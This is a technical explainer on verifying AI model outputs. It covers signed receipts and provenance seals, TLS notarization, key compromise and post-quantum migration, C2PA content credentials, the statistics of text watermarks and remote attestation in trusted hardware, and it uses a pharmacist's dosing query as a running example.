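The quotation "67 mL/min" from the reply "67 mL/min, provided his creatinine is stable" is accurate but misleading. An ordinary signature on the full reply doesn't let a reader who has only the quotation check that it is accurate. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues, 2022) makes this check possible by building a Merkle tree over the words of a text and signing the root. The full reply has seven words, so its tree has the same shape as the one for seven receipts. Someone who quotes the first two words supplies h34 and h567, and the reader's software rebuilds the root. The software can also determine that the quotation is words 1 and 2 of 7, so it can warn that text is missing.

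Boyar and colleagues suggest that a signer could forbid quoting only part of a sentence that contains a word such as "not" or "never". That rule wouldn't help here, because the important word is "provided". Making the sentence the smallest quotable unit would keep this condition, but a quote could still omit a condition in the next sentence. The scheme also isn't meant to keep the missing words secret, and a reader can guess them and test the guesses against h34 and h567. For confidential text, *redactable signatures* hide the removed words, and many also hide where they were.

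A Spanish translation of an output has different bytes from the original, so comparing hashes can't show whether the translation is faithful. The translator can sign an output-transform receipt that links the two versions, but faithfulness is a question of correctness, and the reader needs the original to check it.

A screenshot can't be checked against the reply's hash, because it is a new file with its own hash. Retyping the text from the screenshot doesn't help with AEX, which hashes the whole response object, including an ID and other fields that the screenshot probably doesn't show. A signature on the screenshot can easily break too. Boyar and colleagues note that some schemes require an image to stay identical bit for bit, while Facebook compresses uploaded images. Anyone can also edit a web page before taking the screenshot. It's better to ask for the saved reply and its receipt.

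AEX's canonical form keeps the whitespace inside the text, so an email program that re-wraps the lines will cause a mismatch. Removing all spaces before hashing would avoid these false alarms, but it would also give "2 10 mg tablets" and "210 mg tablets" the same hash. It is safer to keep the original bytes as the reference and treat the re-wrapped text as a reading copy.

Finally, suppose a user who wants to justify a higher dose regenerates the model's reply until it gives a convenient figure. The reply the user keeps has a valid receipt, just as it would if a gateway had chosen it. If the model wrongly gives such a figure 5% of the time, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. To detect the selection, an investigator would need the other nineteen replies, or at least evidence that they existed. The provider may have that evidence in its own log or in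 a separate chain of receipts for each customer, but a user who spreads the attempts over several accounts or providers can still hide most of them.

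## Publisher authentication: who signed the output

Even a complete, unaltered reply could have come from anyone. Suppose a patient sues the hospital two years after the pharmacist set his dose. The hospital's lawyer produces a file with the answer "67 mL/min" and a digital signature, and wants to show that the provider vouched for the answer. That takes four steps:

1. The signature verifies, so somebody who held a particular private key signed exactly these bytes.
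2. The key belongs to the provider.
3. Nobody else could use the key at the time.
4. By signing, the provider meant to vouch for this statement.

Software can settle only the first step by calculation, and even that relies on a signature scheme that nobody can break.

The second step needs evidence from outside the receipt. A forger can sign "76 mL/min" with a new key and put that key in the receipt beside the provider's name. Checking the signature against a key in the receipt therefore shows that the output hasn't changed since it was signed, but not who signed it.

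To link the key to a name, the hospital needs a source that the forger doesn't control. The hospital could have copied the key from the provider's website when it signed the contract, or looked it up in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. It could also accept a certificate, which is a statement by a company called a *certificate authority* that a public key belongs to a given name. Each method relies on somebody else, such as the certificate authority or whoever controls the provider's domain.

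The third step depends on how well the provider guards its key, and on whether users would hear about a theft.

A provider's servers would sign replies automatically, without an employee reading them, so the signature means only what the provider has said it means. Usually that will be little more than "our servers sent this text". If someone asks a model to repeat the sentence "The maximum daily dose is 10 grams", the provider will sign the repetition. A reader who has only the signed reply could mistake it for the model's advice, so a useful signed receipt also covers the request.

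### A worked receipt

Chueayen's format for signed records of AI decisions comes with an example:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `v` | 1 | Format version, which also fixes the signature scheme (Ed25519) |
| `attestation_id`, `trace_id` | Two labels | Identify the receipt and the model call |
| `org_id` | org-test-vectors | The organisation for which the issuer made the decision |
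| `request_hash` | 64 characters | SHA-256 digest of the request |
| `model` | gpt-4o | The model that the issuer names |
| `outcome` | ALLOWED | The issuer let the request go to the provider |
| `policy_applied` | budget_guard | The rules that the issuer says it applied |
| `cost_prevented_eur` | 0 | The issuer's own estimate of money saved |
| `timestamp` | 23 April 2026, 10:15:30 UTC | A time that the issuer chose |
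| `public_key`, `signature` | Two strings | The issuer's key and its signature over all the other fields |

The receipt records whether a request was forwarded and has no hash of the reply, so it couldn't help the lawyer authenticate "67 mL/min". It would be more useful to a hospital that wanted to show it had stopped a request containing patient data, because the receipt would record the outcome as BLOCKED. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) proposes a receipt that covers both the input and the output.

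No field names the issuer either, since `org_id` identifies the organisation the decision concerned. Chueayen requires the verifier to reject the receipt if the key inside it differs from the trusted key the verifier already holds. The verifier also rejects receipts with unknown fields, rebuilds the signed bytes in canonical form and checks the signature.

If everything passes, the verifier knows that the holder of the private key asserted these values and that nobody has altered them since. Chueayen lists five things that the format doesn't establish alone, and says where evidence for them might come from:

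- When the receipt existed: a public log, a witness or a timestamp authority.
- That the named model ran: remote attestation.
- That the issuer left out no decisions: a comparison with a record that the issuer doesn't produce.
- That the decision was correct: something outside any evidence format.
- That a later key theft doesn't undermine old receipts: a public history of keys, or revocation records.

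The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and expires in February 2027 unless the author renews it.

### Seals modelled on email

The same is true of a second draft from August 2026. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) is labeled "Standards Track", but that is the status its author hopes for. The IETF's page for an earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), lists that version as an individual document.

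Flores's seal is a receipt that the provider signs. It names the provider and model, and it covers a hash of the request, a random identifier from the user's software, the time and the exact bytes of the reply. So it would suit the lawyer much better than Chueayen's receipt.

The design borrows from email, where forged sender names were a similar problem. An email domain signs each message (DKIM) and publishes both a list of servers that may send mail for it (SPF) and a policy for messages that fail these checks (DMARC). Flores replaces DKIM with the seal, and replaces SPF and DMARC with a *serving register*, a signed list of each provider's keys, models, network addresses and sealing policy.

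An organisation called a registrar publishes the register, so a dishonest registrar could list a false key under the provider's name. The provider can guard against this by putting a digest of its real keys in its own DNS record. An attacker then needs both the registrar's signing key and control of the provider's domain. Without the digest, the signing key is enough to list a false key that passes as the provider's.

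The verifier must also look up the provider the user meant to contact, not the one named in the seal. Otherwise another registered company could answer the pharmacist's question and sign the reply in its own name, and the software would report a valid seal from a company the pharmacist never chose.

A provider's sealing policy declares that it seals either "all" replies or "none". If the policy is "all", the software must refuse to attribute a reply without a seal to the provider, so a gateway can't get a forged answer accepted just by removing the seal. If the policy is "none", the software treats the reply as unsigned.

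This works only if the verifier can learn the policy. An attacker who can remove seals can often block DNS lookups too, so when a lookup fails, the verifier uses the register instead of assuming the policy is "none". Flores also advises treating a change from "all" to "none" as suspicious. But the policy is of little help with copied text. If a colleague emails "67 mL/min" to the pharmacist, the seal may be missing only because the colleague didn't copy it.

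A streamed reply needs two signatures, because the provider can't sign text the model hasn't written yet. The first arrives at the start and lets the software check the provider, the key and the model's name before it shows anything. The second arrives at the end and covers the text. Different version labels in the signed data, like the tags in AEX, distinguish the two. If the second signature never arrives, the software reports an incomplete exchange. The connection may have dropped, so this doesn't mean the provider was an impostor.

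### When the provider signs nothing

Replies usually arrive without such a seal. The pharmacist's software can still verify which server it is connected to, because TLS authenticates the server as well as encrypting the connection, but it is difficult to prove this to anyone else.

When a connection opens, the server signs the opening messages with the private key for its certificate. The client and server also agree on shared session keys, which encrypt later messages and protect them against changes. The server doesn't sign its replies, and because the client has the same session keys, it could have written and encrypted a false one. A recording of the connection therefore shows that the server took part in the opening exchange, but not what it sent afterwards.

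TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by splitting the client's role between the user and a second party, the notary. Each holds only a share of the session keys, and they use a joint cryptographic computation to send the request and receive the reply. The user must commit to the data received before getting the information needed to forge it. The notary then signs a statement about the session without seeing the plaintext, and the user can later reveal all or part of the reply.

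DECO, a protocol from Cornell, also splits the keys and makes the user commit first. It adds *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The pharmacist could prove that the reply contained a clearance below 70 without disclosing the rest. The proof convinces only the party that held the other share of the keys, so anyone else has to trust that party's signed report.

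With both protocols, a court would have to believe that the user and the second party didn't collude. If they did, they could combine their shares and forge any reply. A notary run by the hospital would therefore be of little use to the hospital's lawyer. The joint computation must also be secure, and the server's certificate must be genuine. The user has to set up the protocol before asking the question, and it slows the connection.

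Even then, the evidence shows only that a particular server sent certain bytes. If the pharmacist connected to a gateway, the evidence identifies the gateway, not the provider behind it.

More simply, the investigator can fetch the provider's stored copy of the reply. Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger of model traffic this way. The method works only if the provider has kept the copy and has not changed it.

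### Is a provider's signature enough?

Advocates of provider signatures argue that signing adds little overhead and is good enough for many purposes. Flores points out that a provider already collects the text of each reply for logging and billing. It would only have to compute one signature when the model finishes, or two if it streams the reply, and users wouldn't wait longer for their text. Users then couldn't pass off an invented reply as the provider's, and the provider would find it hard to deny sending a reply it had signed.

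Signatures can also expose a dishonest gateway. Suppose the pharmacist asks for an expensive model from a provider that seals all its replies, and the gateway calls the provider's cheaper model instead. The gateway can't forge a seal without the provider's key. If it removes the seal, the pharmacist's software detects that it is missing. If it passes the seal on, the pharmacist sees the name of the cheaper model. Flores allows gateways to relay sealed replies because a ban would remove this evidence of the swap.

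Critics answer that the provider supplies the model name in the receipt, so a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model can sign the name of the expensive one and the signature will still verify. Flores accepts this, and says that the seal doesn't detect a false claim but does show who made it. The customer has durable proof of what the provider claimed, but needs other evidence to show that the claim was false.

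A true name can also tell the customer very little, because a provider may use one name for several sets of weights or change the weights behind a name over time. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights, but a customer can't tell from the seals whether the provider does this.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on whom the user suspects. *Real Money, Fake Models* and Wu and colleagues audited resellers and found many replies that didn't match the official models. If a reseller claims to forward requests to an official provider, that provider's signature is well suited to the problem. But many resellers could run openly available models on their own machines, which would make them the provider, signing their own claims. Their signature would give customers some deterrence, depending on how likely someone is to expose a false claim, but customers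 who need more than deterrence need execution evidence.

Providers may also have a commercial reason for not signing. A customer could pass a signed answer to other people, who would then have less reason to pay for their own.

### Stolen keys and old receipts

Suppose a thief in 2028 steals the key the provider used in 2026. The thief writes a receipt for "76 mL/min", dates it March 2026 and signs it. The signature is as mathematically valid as a genuine one. Chueayen acknowledges that a theft casts doubt on every earlier receipt made with the key, and that the format provides no way to tell which are genuine.

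Flores distinguishes between a *retired* key and a *compromised* one. When a provider retires a key in a routine replacement, the seals already made with it stay valid. When someone may have stolen the key, every seal made with it becomes invalid, whatever its date, because a thief can choose the date. Verifiers must not use an expired register, and Flores recommends an expiry time of one hour so that verifiers would learn of a theft quickly.

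The rule stops the thief but also invalidates the lawyer's genuine receipt from 2026. Worse, a provider that regrets a reply could falsely report a theft. Flores admits that an outsider can't distinguish "a genuine compromise from a convenient one", and advises users to save the result of their original check and the register they used. An outside timestamp or a public log entry from before the theft would be stronger evidence, because the thief couldn't have produced it. Flores's rule would still reject the seal, but a court could consider the earlier date.

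Revocation also has to reach the software that checks the signatures. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a recent case in which a security researcher reported that private keys behind eight certificates of eMudhra, a certificate authority, had been compromised. Anyone who holds such a key can issue certificates in other companies' names, so a certificate no longer reliably shows that a key belongs to the company it names, even if that company guards its own keys perfectly. Google blocked the compromised keys in Chrome without users having to update or restart it. According to Ivezic's *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI* (2026), Chrome and Firefox blocked them within hours, but Linux systems, software containers and connected devices could take years. A hospital's receipt checker may well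 be closer to the slower group.

### The December 2026 findings and the move to new signatures

An attacker has to steal each private key separately, but a weakness in the signature scheme could let them forge signatures from the public key alone, with no break-in to detect.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on December 5, 2026. They say in a joint statement that the weaknesses "have always existed" and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum schemes. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are withholding their methods and didn't say what an attack would cost. They also didn't name an algorithm, so the statement doesn't establish that anyone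 can forge a receipt.

Outsiders have tried to infer more from the guidance that the NSA published three days earlier. In it, the NSA tells operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes EdDSA, the family that Ed25519 belongs to. Both Chueayen and Flores use Ed25519, and neither draft yet defines an alternative. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Ed25519 and another common standard, P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, since the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger keys. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the NSA doesn't call the listed algorithms broken or weakened in the guidance.

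Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, gives a reason to take Valsorda's reading seriously. Experts had considered P-256 stronger than RSA-2048, an older type of key. Yet Chrome is withdrawing trust from P-256 for the certificates that certificate authorities use to issue others, but still accepts RSA-2048 there. The NSA also still tolerates RSA-2048 where old systems need it, though Garrett allows that this may simply be an exception for old equipment. The case against Ed25519 is weaker than the case against P-256 because it assumes that the problem affects elliptic curves in general. Anyone designing a receipt format now should still plan for that possibility.

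The main replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reported research results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic's lattice papers include a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

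CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. A provider could sign each reply with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA and tell verifiers to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. The main drawback is size, since an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519.

Adding a new scheme doesn't help while verifiers still accept the old one alone. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old key, any software that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Chueayen's format has a version number that selects the signature scheme, and Flores takes the scheme from the registered key, so both could add ML-DSA later. Flores's approach is safer once there are two schemes, because an attacker who writes a whole receipt can also choose its version number. Some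 issuers will also need new equipment because, according to Garrett, most security chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

Receipts that already exist are harder to protect. If Ed25519 is broken in 2029, the lawyer's receipt from 2026 will be indistinguishable from a new forgery, and the provider can plausibly disown it. The hospital can prepare by hashing its archive of receipts now and having an outside party timestamp the hash with a post-quantum signature. Given the known attacks on hash functions, Chueayen expects SHA-256 to remain useful for detecting changes to old receipts. A forger in 2029 could still produce a valid Ed25519 signature but couldn't add the forged receipt to an archive timestamped three years earlier.

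## Content credentials and watermarks

A receipt helps only people who have it, and it usually isn't included when the pharmacist pastes the model's reply into an email or a colleague forwards a chart that the model drew. Two kinds of mark travel with the output itself. A *content credential* is signed metadata inside a file, and a *watermark* is a statistical pattern in the content.

### What a content credential contains

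Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. Camera makers, news organisations and AI companies all use it.

Suppose the pharmacist asks a hosted model for a dosing chart and gets a PNG image. The provider's software attaches a signed block of metadata, the *manifest*, which contains:

- *Assertions*, which are statements about the file's origin and history. Here they might state that a tool created the file, name the tool, and give the source as "trained algorithmic media", C2PA's term for the output of a trained model.
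- A hash of the file's bytes, which ties the manifest to this file and no other.
- A signature that covers the assertions and the hash.
- The signer's certificate.

The pharmacist's software rehashes the image, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate is trusted. If everything passes, the named party made these assertions about this exact file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a valid signature doesn't certify that an assertion is true, and that C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI.

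The hash stops matching if someone compresses the image or converts it to another format, even if it looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows a *soft binding*, which identifies the image by its appearance or by an embedded watermark. A soft binding survives more changes to the file but is weaker evidence, because an attacker may be able to craft a different image that matches. Often there is no metadata left to check, since a screenshot doesn't copy it.

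### How a text watermark works

Text that someone copies out of a chat window has no file to hold a manifest, so a mark has to be in the wording. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence how the provider's software picks each token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple version:

1. The software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes from one token to the next.
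2. The software slightly raises the probability of the green tokens and then picks a token as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the original question.

The watermarking key can influence whether a model writes "stable" or "steady" when either word fits, but its slight bias won't change the output when only "67" is correct. The number therefore carries almost no watermark.

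Let $T$ be the number of tokens that the detector scores, $G$ the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. If the green list holds half the vocabulary and the passage has 200 scored tokens, text written without the key should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 130, $z$ is 4.2, and about one in 75,000 unmarked passages would reach that count.

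The operator has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 117 green tokens, the *false-positive rate*, the share of unmarked passages that the detector flags, is 0.97%. The table shows what a 1% limit on false positives means for detection if the watermark makes 65% of tokens green:

| Passage | Green tokens needed | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 117 | 98% |
| 200 tokens, edits have erased the signal at half of them | 117 | 41% |
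| 12 tokens, unedited | 11 | 4% |

The pharmacist's reply, "67 mL/min, provided his creatinine is stable", is about as long as the passage in the last row. A watermark would be even harder to detect in the reply, because the model has so few plausible alternatives for the number and the unit.

These calculations assume that each token is an independent coin flip. Real text repeats itself, so detectors for this scheme count each repeated pair of words only once.

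The green-list scheme makes some words more common than the model would. Newer schemes avoid this on average. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method in which the key and the preceding few words replace the usual source of randomness. Candidate tokens compete in a tournament, and the key determines which ones have an advantage. The model still writes "overcast" and "grey" about as often as it would without the watermark.

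OpenAI describes its method, textGrain, as using several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. The software uses the key to select a set, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This preserves more variety between answers to the same prompt but makes the watermark harder to detect. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares it with Gumbel-max, an older scheme in which the key fully determines each choice. Suppose that after editing, a share $n^{-p}$ of a text's $n$ tokens still carries the mark, and that the chance of any token other than the most likely one shrinks like $n^{-q}$. In very long texts, Gumbel-max is detectable if $2p + q < 1$, while textGrain with a fixed number of sets is detectable only if $p + q < 1/2$. With $q = 0.2$ and 10,000 tokens, this means that more than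 about 2.5% of the tokens must still carry the mark for Gumbel-max, and 6.3% for textGrain. The theory ignores constant factors, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

### How a watermark differs from a signature

Unlike a signature, a watermark tolerates some editing. This is useful when a colleague corrects a typo, but it also means that someone can change "67" to "76" in a long report and barely affect the detector's count. A watermark therefore gives no useful evidence that the text is unaltered.

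This kind of text watermark doesn't carry an exact message either. The detector can't recover the original wording, the request or the user's name. Finding the mark is some evidence about execution, since it suggests that one of the provider's models probably processed the text. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a doctor writes a note in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English note is fully watermarked because Claude chose every English word.

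Detecting these watermarks requires a secret key, whereas anyone can check a digital signature with the public key. Publishing the secret key would make the watermark much easier to erase or imitate. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues constructed an alternative in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), which embeds a digital signature in the text so that anyone with the public key can detect the watermark. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't used this approach, and people outside the companies depend on them for access to a text detector.

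### What OpenAI and Anthropic mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older systems. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the marks must be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A code of practice, which Anthropic says has around 190 signatories, gives the details. It exempts code snippets and outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, so the pharmacist's reply needs no watermark.

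Article 50(4) contains a separate duty to disclose. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a system that publishes market commentary on issues of public interest without substantive human editorial review. An invisible mark doesn't replace this notice to readers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text | textGrain in ChatGPT in the EU, announced October 5, 2026; API customers anywhere can turn it on | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide, in models launched since August 2, 2026 and some older ones |
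| Images | Content credentials since 2024; SynthID watermarks announced May 19, 2026 | Content credentials |
| Audio | SynthID watermarks announced July 31, 2026 | Claude doesn't generate audio |
| Public checking tool | Images, audio and PDFs | Content credentials in files |
| Access to the text detector | Approved research, academic and similar institutions | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |

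The dates for OpenAI's images and audio come from OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's public tool checks files for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks from OpenAI. A positive result means an OpenAI tool likely processed the file. If the tool finds neither, the result doesn't show whether OpenAI's tools made the file, which could also have come from another company's model.

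Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark as supported in current models and in several from before August, including Opus 4.7. It warns that Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. Those who can apply to use the detector include regulators, journalists, independent researchers, and businesses that must check their own Claude outputs to comply with the law. Ordinary readers can't currently check whether a colleague's email came from Claude.

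### How often detectors are wrong

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain. The company translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and set the detector to a 1% false-positive rate. Detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in languages below 60%. Even in Spanish, the detector missed nearly a third of the watermarked texts. Substantial paraphrasing or translation makes detection even less likely. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

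Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that for many schemes the 1% false positive rate is an average over all possible keys, whereas a provider uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a provider with the tenth key wrongly flags ten times as much human text as it promised.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per scheme on 12 collections of unmarked text, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. On the worst collection for each scheme, 14.7% of keys for the green-list scheme and 4.5% for textGrain flagged more than 1.5% of passages. A green-list key can happen to favor common word pairs. For example, if many of the nouns that often follow "the" are green, the count of green tokens will be too high in almost any English text. SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding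 tokens instead of one, and few sequences that long are common outside computer code and boilerplate.

No formula gives the false-positive rate of the main detector in the published SynthID-Text method, so its operator has to set the cutoff by testing it on unmarked samples. Dao and colleagues calibrated it on ordinary web pages, and it worked well on similar pages. The most alarming result came on Python code, where every key flagged more than 1.5% of the unmarked files and the average key flagged more than a third. Google and Anthropic may calibrate their own detectors better. The deployed detectors aren't public, and the researchers had to rebuild textGrain's from OpenAI's technical report. But nobody should accuse a programmer based on such a detector without knowing what text its operator calibrated it on.

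For schemes with a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cutoff. To keep the overall risk at 1%, including the risk of having drawn a bad key, they run the detector at $0.01^2/4$, or 0.0025%. At that setting, no key they tested exceeded 1.5%. On 1,000-token passages, detection fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list scheme and stayed at 99.9% for textGrain. Detection falls more on short texts. In the 200-token example, raising the cutoff from 117 green tokens to 129 lowers detection from 98% to about 59%.

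Even if a detector's 1% false positive rate is accurate, far more than 1% of the texts it flags can be unmarked. Suppose a pharmacy school checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 carry a watermark, and the detector finds 60% of marked texts. It flags 30 of the marked essays and misses 20. It also flags about 10 unmarked essays, so roughly a quarter of the flagged essays are unmarked. With a key that flags 2% of unmarked text, that share rises to nearly two in five.

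### Checking both marks

An image can have a credential, a watermark, both or neither. Nemecek and colleagues sort images this way, and each result supports a different conclusion:

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid credential and AI watermark | If the credential discloses AI, two separate signals agree that an AI tool processed the image. If it doesn't, the signed history is probably incomplete, or the detector is wrong | How much the AI contributed; whether the image is accurate |
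| Valid credential only | The signer made these assertions about this exact file | Whether they are true; whether AI played a part that the signer left out |
| AI watermark only | An AI tool probably processed the image at some point | Who handled it and what they changed |
| Neither | Almost nothing | Everything about its origin |

Finding a credential without a watermark isn't suspicious. Anthropic attaches credentials to images and doesn't describe a watermark in their pixels, so an unaltered chart from Claude would give this result.

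In the contradictory case in the first row, an AI image can pass through ordinary editing software and come out with a valid credential that mentions only the editing, without anyone forging a signature. Software that checks only the credential finds no sign of AI, while a watermark detector identifies the image as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed tool that checked whether the two results agreed. Their combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or degraded as a screenshot would. They had made the images and added the watermarks themselves, whereas a check on images from the open internet would encounter many watermarks it can't read.

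A missing mark doesn't show that a person made the content. The model may not support marking, the text may be too short, or someone may have removed the mark by paraphrasing the text or taking a screenshot. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

Watermarks can also end up on the wrong text. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported research showing that attackers could both remove text watermarks and copy them onto other text. Those attacks targeted earlier schemes and may not work on others. Still, a false-positive rate measures only accidental matches, not deliberate attempts to make a human author's work look machine-made. An investigator who finds a watermark in a disputed report should ask for drafts or the provider's stored copy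 before drawing conclusions.

### The privacy objection

The human rights organisation WITNESS (2021) argued that people must be free not to use provenance marks, that the marks shouldn't depend on identity, and that governments and platforms shouldn't make them a condition of being trusted or visible. Its *Harms modelling in the C2PA* gives the example of an activist who accidentally leaves a location in an assertion and becomes a target. It also considers governments that abuse the system to force journalists to identify themselves. A later WITNESS report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, works through seven scenarios involving exposed identities, profiling and surveillance.

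OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their marks contain nothing about the user, so a chart with Claude's credential shows that Claude handled it but doesn't identify the pharmacist who asked for it. Checking a mark can also raise a privacy problem if it involves sending a confidential file to a company. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* avoids this by running in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. OpenAI's tool takes an upload, which the company says it doesn't store unless the law requires it.

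The objection is stronger for cameras and news photographs, where the signer may be a person. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. A photographer who documents abuses could show that an image comes from a particular news agency without revealing who took it, even to the agency, which would then have no name to hand over under pressure. C2PA also lets people redact assertions, such as a location. These methods solve the technical problem well, but they work only if recipients accept anonymous signers. According to the World Privacy Forum, some C2PA users want creators' identities always attached to protect rights in the work. If a government or a large platform took the same view, the photographer would have to give a name or publish without a credential and risk not being believed.

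## Execution evidence from trusted hardware

Neither a signed receipt nor a text watermark helps a pharmacist who suspects the provider of running a cheaper model. Remote attestation relies on a third party, the company that made the provider's chips. That company gives each chip a signing key that the provider isn't supposed to be able to access, and the chip uses the key to sign attestations about the trusted execution environment (TEE).

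### How remote attestation works

Suppose the provider runs an openly available model in a protected virtual machine, the usual form of TEE on current Intel and AMD servers. The pharmacist's software checks the machine before it sends any patient details:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the software that goes into it. The result is the *measurement*. Later components can join it in a hash chain, like the chunks of a streamed reply: $M_i = H(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(\text{component}_i))$.
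2. Software inside the TEE creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The pharmacist's software sends a nonce, $N$.
4. The chip signs a *quote*, in outline
$$Q = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(M,\; v,\; H(N \,\|\, pk)\big),$$
where $M$ is the measurement, $v$ the version of the chip's firmware and $pk$ the public key from step 2.
5. The pharmacist's software verifies the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the chip maker's root key, checks the nonce and the firmware version, and compares $M$ with a value that it approved beforehand.
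6. If everything passes, it opens an encrypted connection tied to $pk$ and sends the question.

If the quote left out $pk$, the provider could get a genuine quote from a protected machine and then answer from an ordinary server. The nonce prevents an old quote from being reused. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the quotes in WhatsApp's AI system originally contained nothing from the client, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved a quote and the connection keys and reused them indefinitely. Compromised firmware can also report a false version, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now checks the version against a certificate that AMD signs, and the app refuses versions that are too old.

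A fresh quote still doesn't identify a particular machine, since every server with the same software has the same measurement. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but then encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented this. Also checking the server's domain name narrows down which machine it could be, but a compromised machine belonging to the right provider could still pass.

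Large models run mostly on GPUs, which the CPU's measurement doesn't cover. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have their own signing keys and can report on their firmware and on whether their protected mode is on, but that report doesn't identify the model. The attested software on the CPU has to check the GPU's report, set up an encrypted link and only then send over the weights and the question. A client that receives the CPU's quote and the GPU's report separately also needs evidence linking them, such as a hash of the GPU's report inside the quote. Otherwise the provider could pair one machine's quote with a report from a GPU in another machine.

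NEAR AI's *Don’t Trust. Verify* describes a commercial service that combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections in this way. NEAR AI reports an added delay of about 5–10%, so speed is not a major obstacle.

### Who does the checking

RFC 9334, the IETF's 2023 architecture for remote attestation, separates the roles involved:

| Role | What it does | In the pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The protected machine |
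| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The software's publisher or an outside reviewer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved values | The pharmacist's software or a checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The pharmacist |

The relying party can pass the attester's evidence to a verifier, or the attester can get a result from the verifier first and present it to the relying party like a passport. In the second arrangement, the relying party has to check how old the result is.

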